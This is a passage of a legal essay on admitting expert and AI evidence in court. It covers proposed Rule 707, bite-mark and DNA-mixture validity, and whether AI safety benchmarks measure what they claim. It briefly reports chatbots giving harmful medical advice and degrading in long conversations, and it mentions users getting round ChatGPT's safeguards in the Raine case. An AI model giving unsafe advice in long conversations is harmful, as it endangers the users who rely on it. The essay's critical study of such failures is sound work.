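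The committee redrafted Rule 707 in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, and a party must give notice before using such evidence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The Justice Department told the committee that it would rather have no Rule 707, because parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that her colleagues already saw this in their cases. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that infers relationships from them, and wanted expert scrutiny of the inference.

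The notes to the redraft include a checklist for judges. It concerns AI output that a party offers as proof, but it also works well on an evaluation of an AI system:

- Are the inputs good enough for a valid result? The drafters had training data in mind. For an evaluation, the questions also matter.
- Has anyone validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case? The developer's short conversations with an older version are weakest here.
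- What records does the system keep, what does it delete, and can someone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can they and the opponent get access, for example through research licences that allow meaningful work?
- Does the opponent know as much about how the process works as a human expert would have to disclose?

The drafters added that if nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that it rarely errs. This matters for an AI scorer, whose maker may be unable to say why it marked a reply as safe but can still compare its marks with clinicians' marks on a few hundred replies. The drafters also suggested instructing jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

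The redraft would cover an AI scorer's verdict on a chatbot's replies, because a doctor who gave that verdict would be giving expert testimony. It would not cover the replies themselves when the developer offers them to show what the chatbot wrote, since they are not then being used as expert opinion. If the developer calls an expert to present the score, Rule 702 applies directly.

The committee postponed a new round of public comment and arranged to hear from AI specialists and trial lawyers first. It set the meeting for 15 October (Lexvisio, 2026) in Boston (PRIA, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* described a symposium on whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes were necessary at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges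 Protest* portrays officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid disputes over how to define AI and over the burden on litigators.

No version of Rule 707 is in force. The parent rules committee next meets on 5 January 2027. Furman told colleagues in May that even a rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028, and a year's delay in publication moves the earliest date to December 2029. For now, a lawyer can offer a judge the redraft's checklist as a sensible list of questions, but not as law.

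### Treating the machine as a speaker

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes another way to close the gap, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements so that judges would exclude them unless an exception applied. As summarised by Solum (2026) in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Bellin thinks the existing rules work well when an expert uses an AI tool, but not when an ordinary witness reports what an AI "told" them. For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit, although the officer's account would be hearsay if a neighbour had done so.

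Bellin's proposal relies on hearsay law, which judges use every day, and does not require an expert for every printout. Furman's committee had dismissed hearsay law as a solution because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI. Bellin could answer that this is a reason to exclude the AI's statement, as hearsay law does with the statements of an absent human witness. The exceptions to hearsay law are a bigger difficulty, because several assume that people tell the truth in certain circumstances, as when a patient describes symptoms to a doctor. No comparable circumstances make a model accurate, so a judge would probably end up asking about error rates anyway.

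In the worked case, Bellin's change would affect the AI scorer more than the chatbot. The man's lawyer offers the chatbot's harmful advice to prove that the man received it, not that it was correct, so it would stay outside the hearsay rule. The developer would need a hearsay exception for the scorer's marks.

### Do the standards change the rulings?

*Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, by Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon (2005), tested whether the choice of standard affected where companies had injury suits heard. A company sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, where Daubert applies. If Daubert were tougher on plaintiffs' experts, companies in Frye states should have moved more of their cases. Cheng and Yoon compared New York, which kept Frye, with neighbouring Connecticut, which had switched to Daubert, and then widened the comparison to other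 states. They found no sign that the choice of standard mattered, and suggested that Daubert's influence came mostly from making judges everywhere more alert to bad science. Their study measures what defence lawyers expected, not how judges ruled, and companies have other reasons to prefer federal court. Still, lawyers spend a great deal of effort on the difference between Frye and Daubert, and the study is a good reason not to spend most of an argument on which standard applies.

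Criminal courts offer a harsher test, because scientists told them directly that some of their evidence was weak. The 2009 National Academies report found that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to connect a trace to a particular person or source with a high degree of certainty. It also found that trial judges rarely excluded or limited the prosecution's experts, even after Daubert. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to President Obama asked whether each method had foundational validity, meaning proof from controlled studies that it can do what its practitioners claim. The advisers found that bite-mark comparison lacked it and that only one properly designed study then supported firearms comparison.

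Most judges kept admitting firearms evidence, often citing its long history in court. Some limited what examiners could say. In 2019 a judge in Washington, D.C. allowed an examiner to testify only that a gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge casing. In the Maryland murder case *Abruquah v. State*, courts considered the firearms evidence under both standards. The trial judge admitted it under the state's version of Frye, then reconsidered after Maryland adopted Daubert and admitted it again. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled, by four votes to three, that the examiner should not have told the jury without qualification that the bullets came from the defendant's gun. Daubert prompted the majority to examine the error-rate studies in detail, but the trial judge had applied the same standard and reached the opposite result.

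An old method therefore has an advantage that does not depend on its accuracy, and AI evaluations do not have it yet. But once a few judges have admitted a popular benchmark, others may cite those rulings in place of evidence of its accuracy, so the earliest challenges deserve the most care.

### The risk for injured claimants

Courts have applied the Daubert standard much more strictly to experts for people suing companies than to experts for prosecutors. Michael Risinger's *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000) reviewed rulings from the first years after Daubert. In 67 federal appeals over the prosecution's experts, the government won all but six, and only one appeal ended with the testimony excluded. In civil cases, defendants challenging plaintiffs' experts won most of the time.

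These counts cannot show who deserved to win, because plaintiffs may have brought weaker science and Risinger could count only reported rulings. Money is also part of the explanation. A drug company can hire several specialists to challenge one expert's opinion, while a criminal defendant with an appointed lawyer may struggle to get any expert at all. An AI developer facing a suit would be in the drug company's position.

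Excluding an expert can also hurt an injured plaintiff more than a prosecutor. A prosecutor who loses one expert may still have witnesses and a confession, but a plaintiff who loses the only expert on causation usually loses the case before a jury hears it. The legal scholar Margaret Berger argued in the 1990s that requiring plaintiffs to prove causation rewards companies for not researching the dangers of their products. AI developers have the same incentive if a court requires the plaintiff to present published tests of long conversations and the companies have never run any.

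Some exclusions were clearly right. American regulators reapproved Bendectin's drug combination in 2013, and the science has not supported the Daubert families. Joiner's case is less clear. Also in 2013, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PCBs as a cause of cancer in humans, but mainly because of evidence on melanoma, which does not vindicate his lung-cancer claim. Nobody keeps a registry of injured people who lost because a judge wrongly excluded sound evidence, so the harm from excessive strictness is even harder to count than wrongful convictions, which DNA testing sometimes reveals.

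### England and Ontario

English law once required a party in a criminal case to show that a computer had been working properly before relying on its records. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999. Courts now presume that a computer worked unless the other side produces some evidence that it did not. In the Horizon cases, the accused therefore had to find evidence of faults in a system when the Post Office and its supplier held the error records. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption.

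That presumption would do little harm if it covered only whether a computer had saved the chatbot's replies correctly. It becomes dangerous if a judge extends it to an AI scorer, because a scorer can work as its developers built it and still miss subtle medical errors. Presuming that the scorer works properly therefore does not establish that its marks are right.

Ontario is writing rules instead of relying on a presumption. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee had drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November 2026. Litigants there should look for that text before relying on American cases.

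### The worked case under these rules

If the injured man sues in a US federal court, his lawyer can offer the developer's report as evidence against the developer straight away, to show that staff tested only short conversations. She should make clear that she is not vouching for the clean score, or the developer may ask the judge to let the jury accept that score as accurate.

When the developer offers the report in its own defence, the judge should ask what it is meant to prove. If the claim is that the company took some care over short medical questions, an engineer who explains the test and the scorer's accuracy could probably satisfy Rule 702. If the claim is that the version the man used was safe in long conversations, the developer has to show that results from an older model in shorter exchanges also apply to that version. So far it has offered no evidence that they do, and the judge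 should exclude that opinion, as *Joiner* allows. The lawyer should ask for a separate ruling on each claim, since admitting the report generally would let the developer treat proof of the first claim as proof of the second in its closing argument.

The man's expert will want to test long conversations, and the developer will object that the method is new, that its error rate is unknown and that the expert invented it for the lawsuit. The best answer is to borrow a method from AI developers, such as OpenAI's multi-round test of GPT-4o, which shows that plaintiffs did not invent the approach. The expert can follow a published procedure, set the plan before running the test and measure how often the scorers disagree. A judge may still exclude the test if it was run on a different version of the model from the one that answered the man.

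Excluding both tests would favour the developer, because the man has to prove his case and the developer can win without proving anything. The man would still have the saved chat, which shows that the chatbot failed once, but he would have no expert evidence on how often it fails in long conversations or whether a reasonable test would have found the problem. If the developer holds the only copy of the relevant version, the man's lawyer should ask the judge to order access to it before ruling that his expert tested the wrong one.

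## Checking that the test measures what is claimed

We need to know what the test measures before we can decide whether the developer's 300 short conversations support a claim about long ones. Forensic dentists skipped that step when, for decades, they told juries that a bite mark on a victim's skin came from the defendant's teeth, although hardly anyone had checked the assumptions behind the comparison.

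### The premises behind a bite-mark match

An examiner first decides whether an injury is a human bite. If so, the examiner photographs it, takes a cast of the suspect's teeth, and judges whether the two correspond, often by laying a tracing of the teeth's biting edges over the photograph. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised President Obama, identified two premises the method depends on, that people's front teeth differ substantially and that skin records those differences reliably. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added a third premise, that the examiner can read the record correctly.

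The best-known support for the first premise came from a 1984 study of 397 bites in wax. It measured 12 features in each bite and put the chance of two people sharing all of them at less than one in six trillion. That calculation treated the features as unrelated, though a crowded tooth tends to push its neighbour out of line too. The study also never compared the 397 bites with one another. Mary Bush and colleagues later used a 3D scanner to compare 344 dental casts and found 32 matches on five teeth, when the 1984 assumptions put the chance of finding even one below one in a million.

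Bite marks were less accurate in skin than in wax. In 2015, two researchers pressed dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers, who held their arms in one of four positions. Skin stretching distorted the width of single teeth in the marks by up to 54 percent and the width of the whole arch by up to 42 percent. The volunteers sat still, but a victim may struggle, and the wound then swells and heals. When Bush's group used one set of teeth to bite cadavers repeatedly, no two marks looked the same.

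Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty tested the examiners themselves in 2015. They showed photographs of 100 injuries to analysts certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology, the profession's own certifying body, and asked each analyst:

1. Is there enough here to say whether this is a human bite?
2. Is it a human bite, suggestive of one, or not one?
3. Can you make out distinct arches and tooth marks?

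According to PCAST, 38 analysts finished, and they were unanimous on the first question in only 4 of the 100 cases. At least nine in ten agreed on all three answers in just 8 cases. (Sauerwein and colleagues report 39 analysts and the same 8 percent.) The exercise measured agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knew for certain what had caused each injury. But analysts who contradict one another cannot all be right, and these analysts disagreed at the first step, before any comparison with a suspect's teeth.

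A few researchers did test accuracy, using bites whose source they knew. In one experiment, a machine bit live pigs with three sets of teeth, and examiners saw casts of two of those sets plus an unrelated one. When the correct cast was missing, the board-certified dentists still matched the mark to one of the other casts 17 percent of the time. Most other experiments always included the correct cast. PCAST objected to this "closed-set" design because an examiner can score well by picking the nearest fit, while in a real case the biter may not be among the suspects.

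### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST separated two questions that courts had tended to treat as one. The first is whether a method has foundational validity, which requires empirical studies showing that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST accepted only "black-box" studies, in which many examiners each judge many samples whose true source the researchers know. Several independent groups should run these studies, under conditions like those of real casework.

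Validity as applied concerns a single case. The examiner must have shown an ability to use the method, have used it properly, and share the notes so that others can check the work. The examiner must also show that the samples in the studies resemble the evidence in the case, and claim no more accuracy than the studies support. The council meant foundational validity and validity as applied to match the last two requirements of Rule 702, that the methods be reliable and that they be reliably applied.

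The council advised against spending much money to rescue bite-mark analysis because it fell so far short of the first standard. Sauerwein and colleagues considered more than 400 sources and found that the data supported none of the three premises. NIST made only minor changes to the final version and kept the same conclusions, according to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023). The national forensic standards body then barred its dental subcommittee from writing standards on recognising or comparing bite marks.

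Forensic dentists objected to the review. AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video* accuses the reviewers of misusing terms, generalising too broadly and lacking expertise in the field. It argues that they should have asked odontologists with a range of views to comment on the main findings. The reviewers had drawn on a two-day meeting in 2019 that included odontologists who disagreed with one another. Consulting more dentists might have improved the wording, but it could not have supplied the missing accuracy studies.

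The Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility, and prosecutors complained that the council had set a standard few established methods could meet. That complaint has some force for methods supported by one good study, but not for bite-mark analysis, where the existing studies are evidence against the method's validity.

### Earlier rulings and long experience in place of studies

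In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court upheld a conviction that depended on an unusually clear bite on the victim's nose. The judges acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people by their bites. But the dentists had used familiar tools, such as casts and photographs, and the jurors could see the fit for themselves in the exhibits. Later courts cited *Marx* as if it had settled the reliability of bite marks in general, including much fainter ones, and their rulings became precedents in turn without adding any data.

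PCAST said that when new facts overturn old assumptions, courts should look at the science again. It left lawyers to determine whether any past case had been wrongly decided.

Witnesses also relied on their years in practice. Researchers in Australia tested the value of this experience by showing 15 forensic dentists six injuries. Living victims had confirmed that five of them were bites. The dentists with more than 20 years' experience varied most in their opinions on whether a mark came from human teeth. PCAST also gave little weight to bite-mark examiners' own belief in the method.

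Prosecutors made a subtler argument as late as January 2025, in the Louisiana case of Jimmie Duncan. They acknowledged doubts about bite-mark analysis but argued that there was no consensus that it was junk science (KRVS, 2025). Accepting this argument would require the defence to prove the method worthless, when the side offering an expert should have to show that the method works.

### Duncan and McCrory, from testimony to reversal

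Haley Oliveaux, the 23-month-old daughter of Duncan's girlfriend, died in 1993. Duncan said he had left her in the bath and come back to find her face down in the water. A pathologist, Steven Hayne, reported bite marks on her body and brought in a dentist, Michael West. A video shows West pressing a mould of Duncan's teeth onto the child's skin. According to Finn's *La. Supreme Court overturns conviction of man*, experts cited in the court's ruling said this destroyed evidence and created marks. According to the Innocence Project, which represents Duncan, the jury never saw the video. It convicted him of first-degree murder in 1998, and he went to death row.

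West's method would have been improper even if bite-mark comparison had a sound foundation, so the case failed both of PCAST's tests. A lawyer challenging an AI result should look for both kinds of failure, since the lawyer can win on one without proving the other.

Judge Alvin Sharp vacated the conviction in 2025, and the Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld that decision on 29 June 2026. *Louisiana Supreme Court Announces Framework Governing Factual Innocence Claims* (Reutter, 2026) notes that this was the court's first application of the state's factual innocence law. Duncan had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that no rational juror would have convicted him of first-degree murder if the new evidence had been available. The bite marks were only part of that evidence. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Louisiana Supreme Court Affirms Lower Court’s Vacatur and Factual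 Innocence Finding* also describes new expert testimony that Haley drowned by accident, and earlier head injuries that could have explained her death. Justice Cade Cole wrote that the new evidence undermined the forensic and medical core of the state's case, rather than just offering "a competing interpretation" of the old evidence.

The district attorney had told the justices that he would retry Duncan and did not need bite marks to show that Duncan had been alone with the child. After the ruling, he told KATC, "We are weighing our options now" (*Louisiana Supreme Court upholds ruling tossing West Monroe man's death row conviction*). Duncan has been out of prison since late 2025.

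In 1985 an Alabama jury convicted Charles McCrory of killing his wife, Julie, after a dentist, Richard Souviron, matched a supposed bite on her body to McCrory's teeth. Souviron later withdrew his opinion. Just before a 2021 hearing, prosecutors offered McCrory his freedom if he would plead guilty, according to The Intercept's *A Bogus Bite Mark Sent Him to Prison for Murder* (2022). He refused and is still in prison. The state courts upheld his conviction, and in July 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that the law gives people convicted on discredited science too few ways to get back into court.

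On 21 September 2026 a federal judge, R. Austin Huffaker Jr., vacated McCrory's conviction. *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder* (Segura and Smith, 2026) reported that Huffaker called the case "thin" and wrote that bite-mark analysis "amounts to nothing more than rank speculation." He gave the state six months to retry McCrory or release him. In October the state attorney general asked Huffaker to reconsider, and McCrory was still in prison late that month, 41 years after the trial.

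Oregon also released Robert Lyons this year, who had been convicted of a 1989 murder after police relied on bite-mark analysis (Wilson 2026, *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science*).

### What AI benchmarks claim to measure

An AI benchmark also rests on the premise that its score reflects the thing it is named after, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a score does this. A test called "medical safety" that consists of questions about paracetamol doses may give the same score every time and still have poor construct validity.

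In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Almost all had a weakness in at least one area. About half claimed to measure something abstract without defining it clearly, and 27 percent relied on convenience sampling, which means using material that is easy to get. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, so with the rest, readers could not tell a real difference from chance. The reviewers gave the example of a mathematics test built from an exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work by hand, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model handles awkward ones.

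The review covers published research benchmarks, and many developers' safety tests are private. A lawyer can't use it to show that a particular company's test is bad, any more than a general finding about forensic dentists shows what West did. It is more useful for suggesting questions, such as what the developer means by "unsafe", where the test items came from, and whether anything connects a higher score with safer behaviour.

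PCAST's black-box study is a good model for answering the last question, but it requires a known correct answer. Researchers can make a bite mark with known teeth and see whether an examiner names the right person. They have no such answer for a chatbot's safety, so the nearest equivalent is to run the evaluation on several models, measure separately how each behaves with real users, and see whether the scores predict the behaviour.

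### Whether scores predict behaviour in use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a study in which 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and were asked what condition might be involved and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally turn to at home. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, and chose the right course of action no more often than the control group.

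Part of the problem was how participants and the chatbot communicated. Participants left out symptoms, and they often did not take up a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned. The researchers also found that two tests that are easier to run, exam-style medical questions and conversations with simulated patients, would not have predicted the result. Exam questions resemble the closed-set bite tests because the right answer is on the page and the model only has to pick it.

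The participants were not ill and the chatbots date from 2024, so the size of the gap may be different for current products. The result still matters for anyone offering a medical benchmark score as proof of how safely patients will use a chatbot. The Florida complaint against OpenAI probably refers to this study when it describes people whose self-diagnoses were no better with AI.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either complete in one message or spread over several. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the tasks were spread over several messages. The models were also less consistent from one attempt to the next and often settled on an early wrong guess. The study used simulated users and tasks such as writing code and solving math problems, so it did not measure safety. But it shows that testers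 cannot assume a model's score on single messages will carry over to a conversation, even when the task is otherwise the same.

Conversation length also needs a definition. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations that doctors helped to write and grade. A developer could fairly describe it as testing conversations rather than isolated questions, but the conversations average 2.6 turns, and the longest has 19. A weeks-long conversation with a chatbot about someone's medication is well outside that range.

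### The Raine figures

The dispute in the Raines' suit also centres on the premise that short tests can stand in for long conversations. The family treat GPT-4o's drop from a perfect score on single questions to 73.5 percent as a measure of how its performance changes as a conversation goes on.

The two figures come from different sets of questions. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5 system card that it had built a harder set, from conversations closer to real use, because models scored too close to the maximum on the older one for it to be useful. The new conversations ran over several turns, but they were also in many languages and deliberately less straightforward. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the drop came from length. The 73.5 percent score also doesn't mean that GPT-4o failed a quarter of real users in distress. OpenAI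 has warned in later system cards that it makes such sets difficult on purpose and that their failure rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

The figures are fairly good evidence for the narrower claim that a model could get a perfect score on the old test and still fail many questions closer to real use. Whether that helps the Raines depends on timing. OpenAI published the harder results in August 2025, four months after Adam's death and more than a year after GPT-4o's release, so his family would still have to show that OpenAI could and should have run such a test earlier. The company's internal records of when it first noticed the old test becoming less useful would help them more than the system card.

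In its November 2025 court answer, OpenAI cited the chat history, denied causing Adam's death, and blamed misuse of the product, including getting round its safeguards in breach of the terms of use. Its answer did not depend on the scores. The misuse argument is also relevant to what the test measured. If a company knows that some users will try to get round its safeguards, a test made up of plain, direct questions leaves those users out.

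A cleaner experiment would settle the question about length. A tester would ask a model the same set of questions twice, once with each question at the start of a fresh conversation and once after fifty or a hundred messages. A difference between the two scores could then only come from the earlier messages.

### The developer's short test

The injured man's lawyer can apply the same method to the developer's report by listing each claim the jury would have to accept and asking what supports it.

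| What the developer needs the jury to accept | What its report offers | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations stand in for long ones | Nothing | The same questions asked early and late in a conversation |
| The staff's questions resemble patients' questions | The staff's own judgement | Comparison with a random sample of stored user questions |
| A reply marked safe is medically safe | Marks of unknown accuracy | Clinicians marking the same replies without seeing the first marks |
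| The earlier version behaves like the one the man used | Nothing | The same test run on both versions |

The first three rows concern foundational validity, meaning whether a test of this kind can support a claim about medical safety in long conversations. The problem in the last row concerns validity as applied, and it would remain however good the developer's medical safety test was.

In a bite-mark case, the hardest step is usually applying general studies to one mark on one body, which lawyers call reasoning from the group to the individual. In the worked case, the saved chat settles that step, and the difficulty lies in the earlier step of applying test results to the product people use.

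### When an imperfect test still informs

The developer can reasonably reply that no test copies real life exactly, and that a court that threw out every imperfect evaluation would have none left. Even a test with a high error rate can give a court useful evidence. Suppose ten people are equally likely to have left a bite, and an examiner always recognises the true biter but wrongly matches one innocent person in six, as the dentists did with the pigs. A match raises a suspect's chance of being the biter from 10 percent to 40 percent, because examining all ten would produce, on average, one true match and one and a half false ones. That is much weaker evidence than a jury would take "these are his teeth" to mean.

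The calculation works only because the error rate is known. In an actual case the bruise is on a person who fought back, and nobody has measured how often examiners are wrong about such marks. The developer's test of short conversations has the same gap when it is used as evidence about long ones. The test found no failures, which puts the failure rate in short conversations below about 1 percent. If good studies had shown that models fail at most five times as often in long conversations, the court could infer a rate below about 5 percent there. Without such a study, the result sets no useful limit on the failure rate in long conversations, and GPT-4o's perfect score on OpenAI's older test shows that passing easy questions may guarantee little.

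An imperfect test is more informative when its known flaws work against the party relying on it. If the developer's staff had found unsafe advice even in short, simple conversations, the man's lawyer could use that with some confidence, since few people would expect a harder test to produce fewer failures. A clean result on an easy test is weaker evidence for the developer, because the test's easiness makes a clean result more likely. The developer would be in a far stronger position with a clean result from long conversations that outside doctors had designed to be difficult.

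A flawed test can also be useful for comparisons. If the developer ran the same 300 conversations on two versions and the newer one gave 20 unsafe replies where the older gave none, something got worse, even if the test doesn't measure what its name claims. The developer would still need to rule out a change in the test setup, and the result would not show how either version behaves after fifty messages.

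## Finding the error rate and how far testers disagree

Before relying on a test, a court needs to know how often it gives a wrong answer and how often a second tester would give a different answer. DNA analysis exposed the errors of other forensic fields, but it also has problems with errors and disagreement between testers. Different laboratories arrive at the same profile when a sample holds plenty of DNA from one person, but they often disagree on a DNA mixture, which holds DNA from two or more people.

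### How analysts read a DNA mixture

A forensic DNA test examines twenty or more places in the genome where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies between people. At each place, a person inherits one version, or allele, from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA millions of times, sorts the copies by length and produces a chart on which each allele appears as a peak. One person's DNA normally produces one or two peaks at each place, so three or more peaks at several places mean that more than one person left DNA.

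The analyst must then work out which peaks belong together. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) compare the task to separating several fingerprints laid on top of one another. Suppose two people left a mixture with four peaks of equal height at one place. Those peaks could pair up in three ways, and nothing at that place favours any of them. If one person left far more DNA than the other, the two tall peaks go together, as do the two short ones.

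Extra contributors make the task harder because people share alleles. Four people could have eight different alleles at one place, but they may have only four between them, and the chart then looks like it came from two people. With only a few cells to work from, the copying step can randomly miss an allele (drop-out) or pick up a stray one (drop-in). Copying also produces small false peaks, called stutter, which can look exactly like the alleles of someone who left very little DNA. If the chart lacks an allele that the suspect has, the analyst must decide whether that clears the suspect or the allele dropped out.

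### The likelihood ratio, with a small example

Analysts often express the strength of a DNA comparison as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. For example, a swab from a victim's body might show four alleles, A, B, C and D, at one place in the DNA. Each makes up a tenth of the alleles found there in the population. The victim has A and B, and the suspect has C and D.

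If those two people left the DNA, the analyst should see exactly these four peaks, so the probability of seeing them is 1. If the victim and a stranger left it, the stranger must have C and D, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2 percent. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50.

Now suppose the swab came from a door handle, so the analyst cannot assume that the victim's DNA is there. If the suspect and a stranger left the DNA, the stranger must have A and B, which again has a probability of 2 percent. If two strangers left it, the probability that they have these four alleles between them is 24 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.24 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 8, even though the peaks are the same, because the analyst is comparing different explanations.

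Analysts multiply the ratios from separate places in the DNA, so the combined ratio can run into the billions. A ratio of 50 multiplies whatever odds the other evidence supports by 50. It does not mean that the odds are 50 to 1 that the suspect left the DNA. In the earlier bite-mark calculation, a likelihood ratio of 6 raised a 10 percent suspicion to 40 percent.

Butler and colleagues cite a textbook example in which a mixture profile covering only two places in the DNA produces likelihood ratios from 8 to 4,143. The highest figure comes from assuming that the victim contributed to the mixture. The lowest comes from comparing the suspect with an untested brother instead of an unrelated stranger. They conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because every figure depends on somebody's assumptions.

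### The same mixtures in many laboratories

*NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* (Butler, Kline and Coble, 2018) describes two exercises in which NIST sent identical DNA charts to many laboratories and compared their answers. In the first, in 2005, seven laboratories examined the same two-person mixture and calculated how rare the lesser contributor's profile was. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 435,000 to rarer than 1 in a quadrillion, a spread of almost ten orders of magnitude. In another case, where the person of interest had left most of the DNA, the laboratories at those two extremes gave nearly the same figure, so the size of the disagreement depended on how hard the sample was.

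The second exercise, MIX13, gave 108 laboratories five invented cases in 2013. In the fifth, police had found a ski mask near a bank robbery. The researchers had mixed equal amounts of DNA from four people, chosen so that no place on the chart showed more than four alleles. Each laboratory received the profiles of three suspects. Two were in the mixture, and the third, labelled 5C, was not.

Seventy-four laboratories (69 percent) included 5C, seven excluded him, and 27 called the result inconclusive. Most of those that included him also calculated what share of the population would fit the mixture equally well, and their answers ranged from 1 in 9 to 1 in 344,000. A jury would have taken a figure like 1 in 344,000 as powerful evidence against an innocent man.

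The 69 percent is not an error rate for casework. Profile 5C did not belong to a real person. The researchers built it from the alleles of the four contributors after failing to find a fifth person in their collection who fitted. They say they could have found several real people if they had designed the mixture for only one of the two commercial test kits. NIST's *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2018) adds that the exercise was not designed to measure performance rigorously, and that some laboratories skipped the second review they would carry out in a real case. In the other four cases, only two laboratories included someone whose DNA was not in the mixture, each with a statistic so weak that about one person in two or three would have fitted.

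But the exercise did find a kind of sample on which most laboratories, following their own procedures, would have implicated the wrong man. Three of the 90 laboratories that used charts from one test kit excluded 5C. Four of the 18 that used the other kit excluded him, because it covered an extra place in the DNA where one of his alleles was missing.

Analysts in the same laboratory disagreed as well. One laboratory had 16 analysts work separately, and the gap between their lowest and highest statistics reached 13 orders of magnitude. When a laboratory sends only one analyst to court, it can unintentionally hide this kind of disagreement.

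An AI developer could run a similar exercise cheaply by giving the same transcripts to several scorers. The usual measure, the percentage of replies on which two scorers agree, can mislead when unsafe replies are rare. Suppose two doctors mark the same 300 replies and each finds 15 unsafe, but only 5 are on both lists. They agree on 280 replies, or 93 percent, but they agree on only 5 of the 25 replies that at least one of them marked unsafe.

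### What software changed

Only one of the 108 laboratories used probabilistic genotyping, a newer kind of software, on the ski mask, and that laboratory correctly excluded 5C. The software computes a likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture. An analyst enters the chart, an estimate of how many people contributed and the two explanations to compare. The program tries many combinations of profiles and gives more weight to those that fit the peaks well. The most advanced programs also account for peak heights, stutter and the chance of drop-out. Older methods mostly treated an allele as either present or absent.

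Different users of the same program can get similar results. In one study that Butler and colleagues review, three laboratories ran the program STRmix on identical input files for 265 profiles, and more than 92 percent of the likelihood ratios were within a factor of ten. Cybergenetics (2023), which makes the rival program TrueAllele, claims that every qualified user gets the same answer from the same data. That consistency would be an advantage over the laboratories in MIX13, but it wouldn't show that the answers are correct.

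Comparing two programs is a harder test. A 2024 study ran STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 mixtures and made 152 comparisons. The two likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52 percent of comparisons, but differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26 percent. The researchers thought that only 14 of the 152 differences (9 percent) would have affected the conclusion about a person. That is reasonable, since a jury would take much the same meaning from a ratio of a trillion as from one of a quadrillion. The worst case was a four-person mixture with a small amount of degraded DNA. One program gave a ratio of more than a million in favour of a person having contributed, and the other gave more than a million against.

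### Two programs in real cases

The best-known courtroom disagreement arose in *People v. Hillary*. Nick Hillary, a college soccer coach in Potsdam, New York, was accused of murdering twelve-year-old Garrett Phillips in 2011. TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result for DNA from under the boy's fingernail. Prosecutors then turned to STRmix, which supported the claim that Hillary had contributed to the sample. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory, which had tested the sample, had not validated the program itself and so could not show that it worked on samples processed by the laboratory's methods. The judge therefore did not have to decide which program was right. Hillary was later acquitted.

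In the case that Thompson (2023) analysed in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, both programs favoured the accused, but their figures differed enough that they could change which way a juror leaned. A Californian charged with drug possession had asked for DNA tests. STRmix found the evidence 24 times more probable if he had not contributed DNA, while TrueAllele put the figure between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. If a juror thought, from the other evidence, that the odds were 100 to 1 that he had handled the drugs, the STRmix figure would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1, still against him. The lower TrueAllele figure would make them 12,000 to 1 in his favour.

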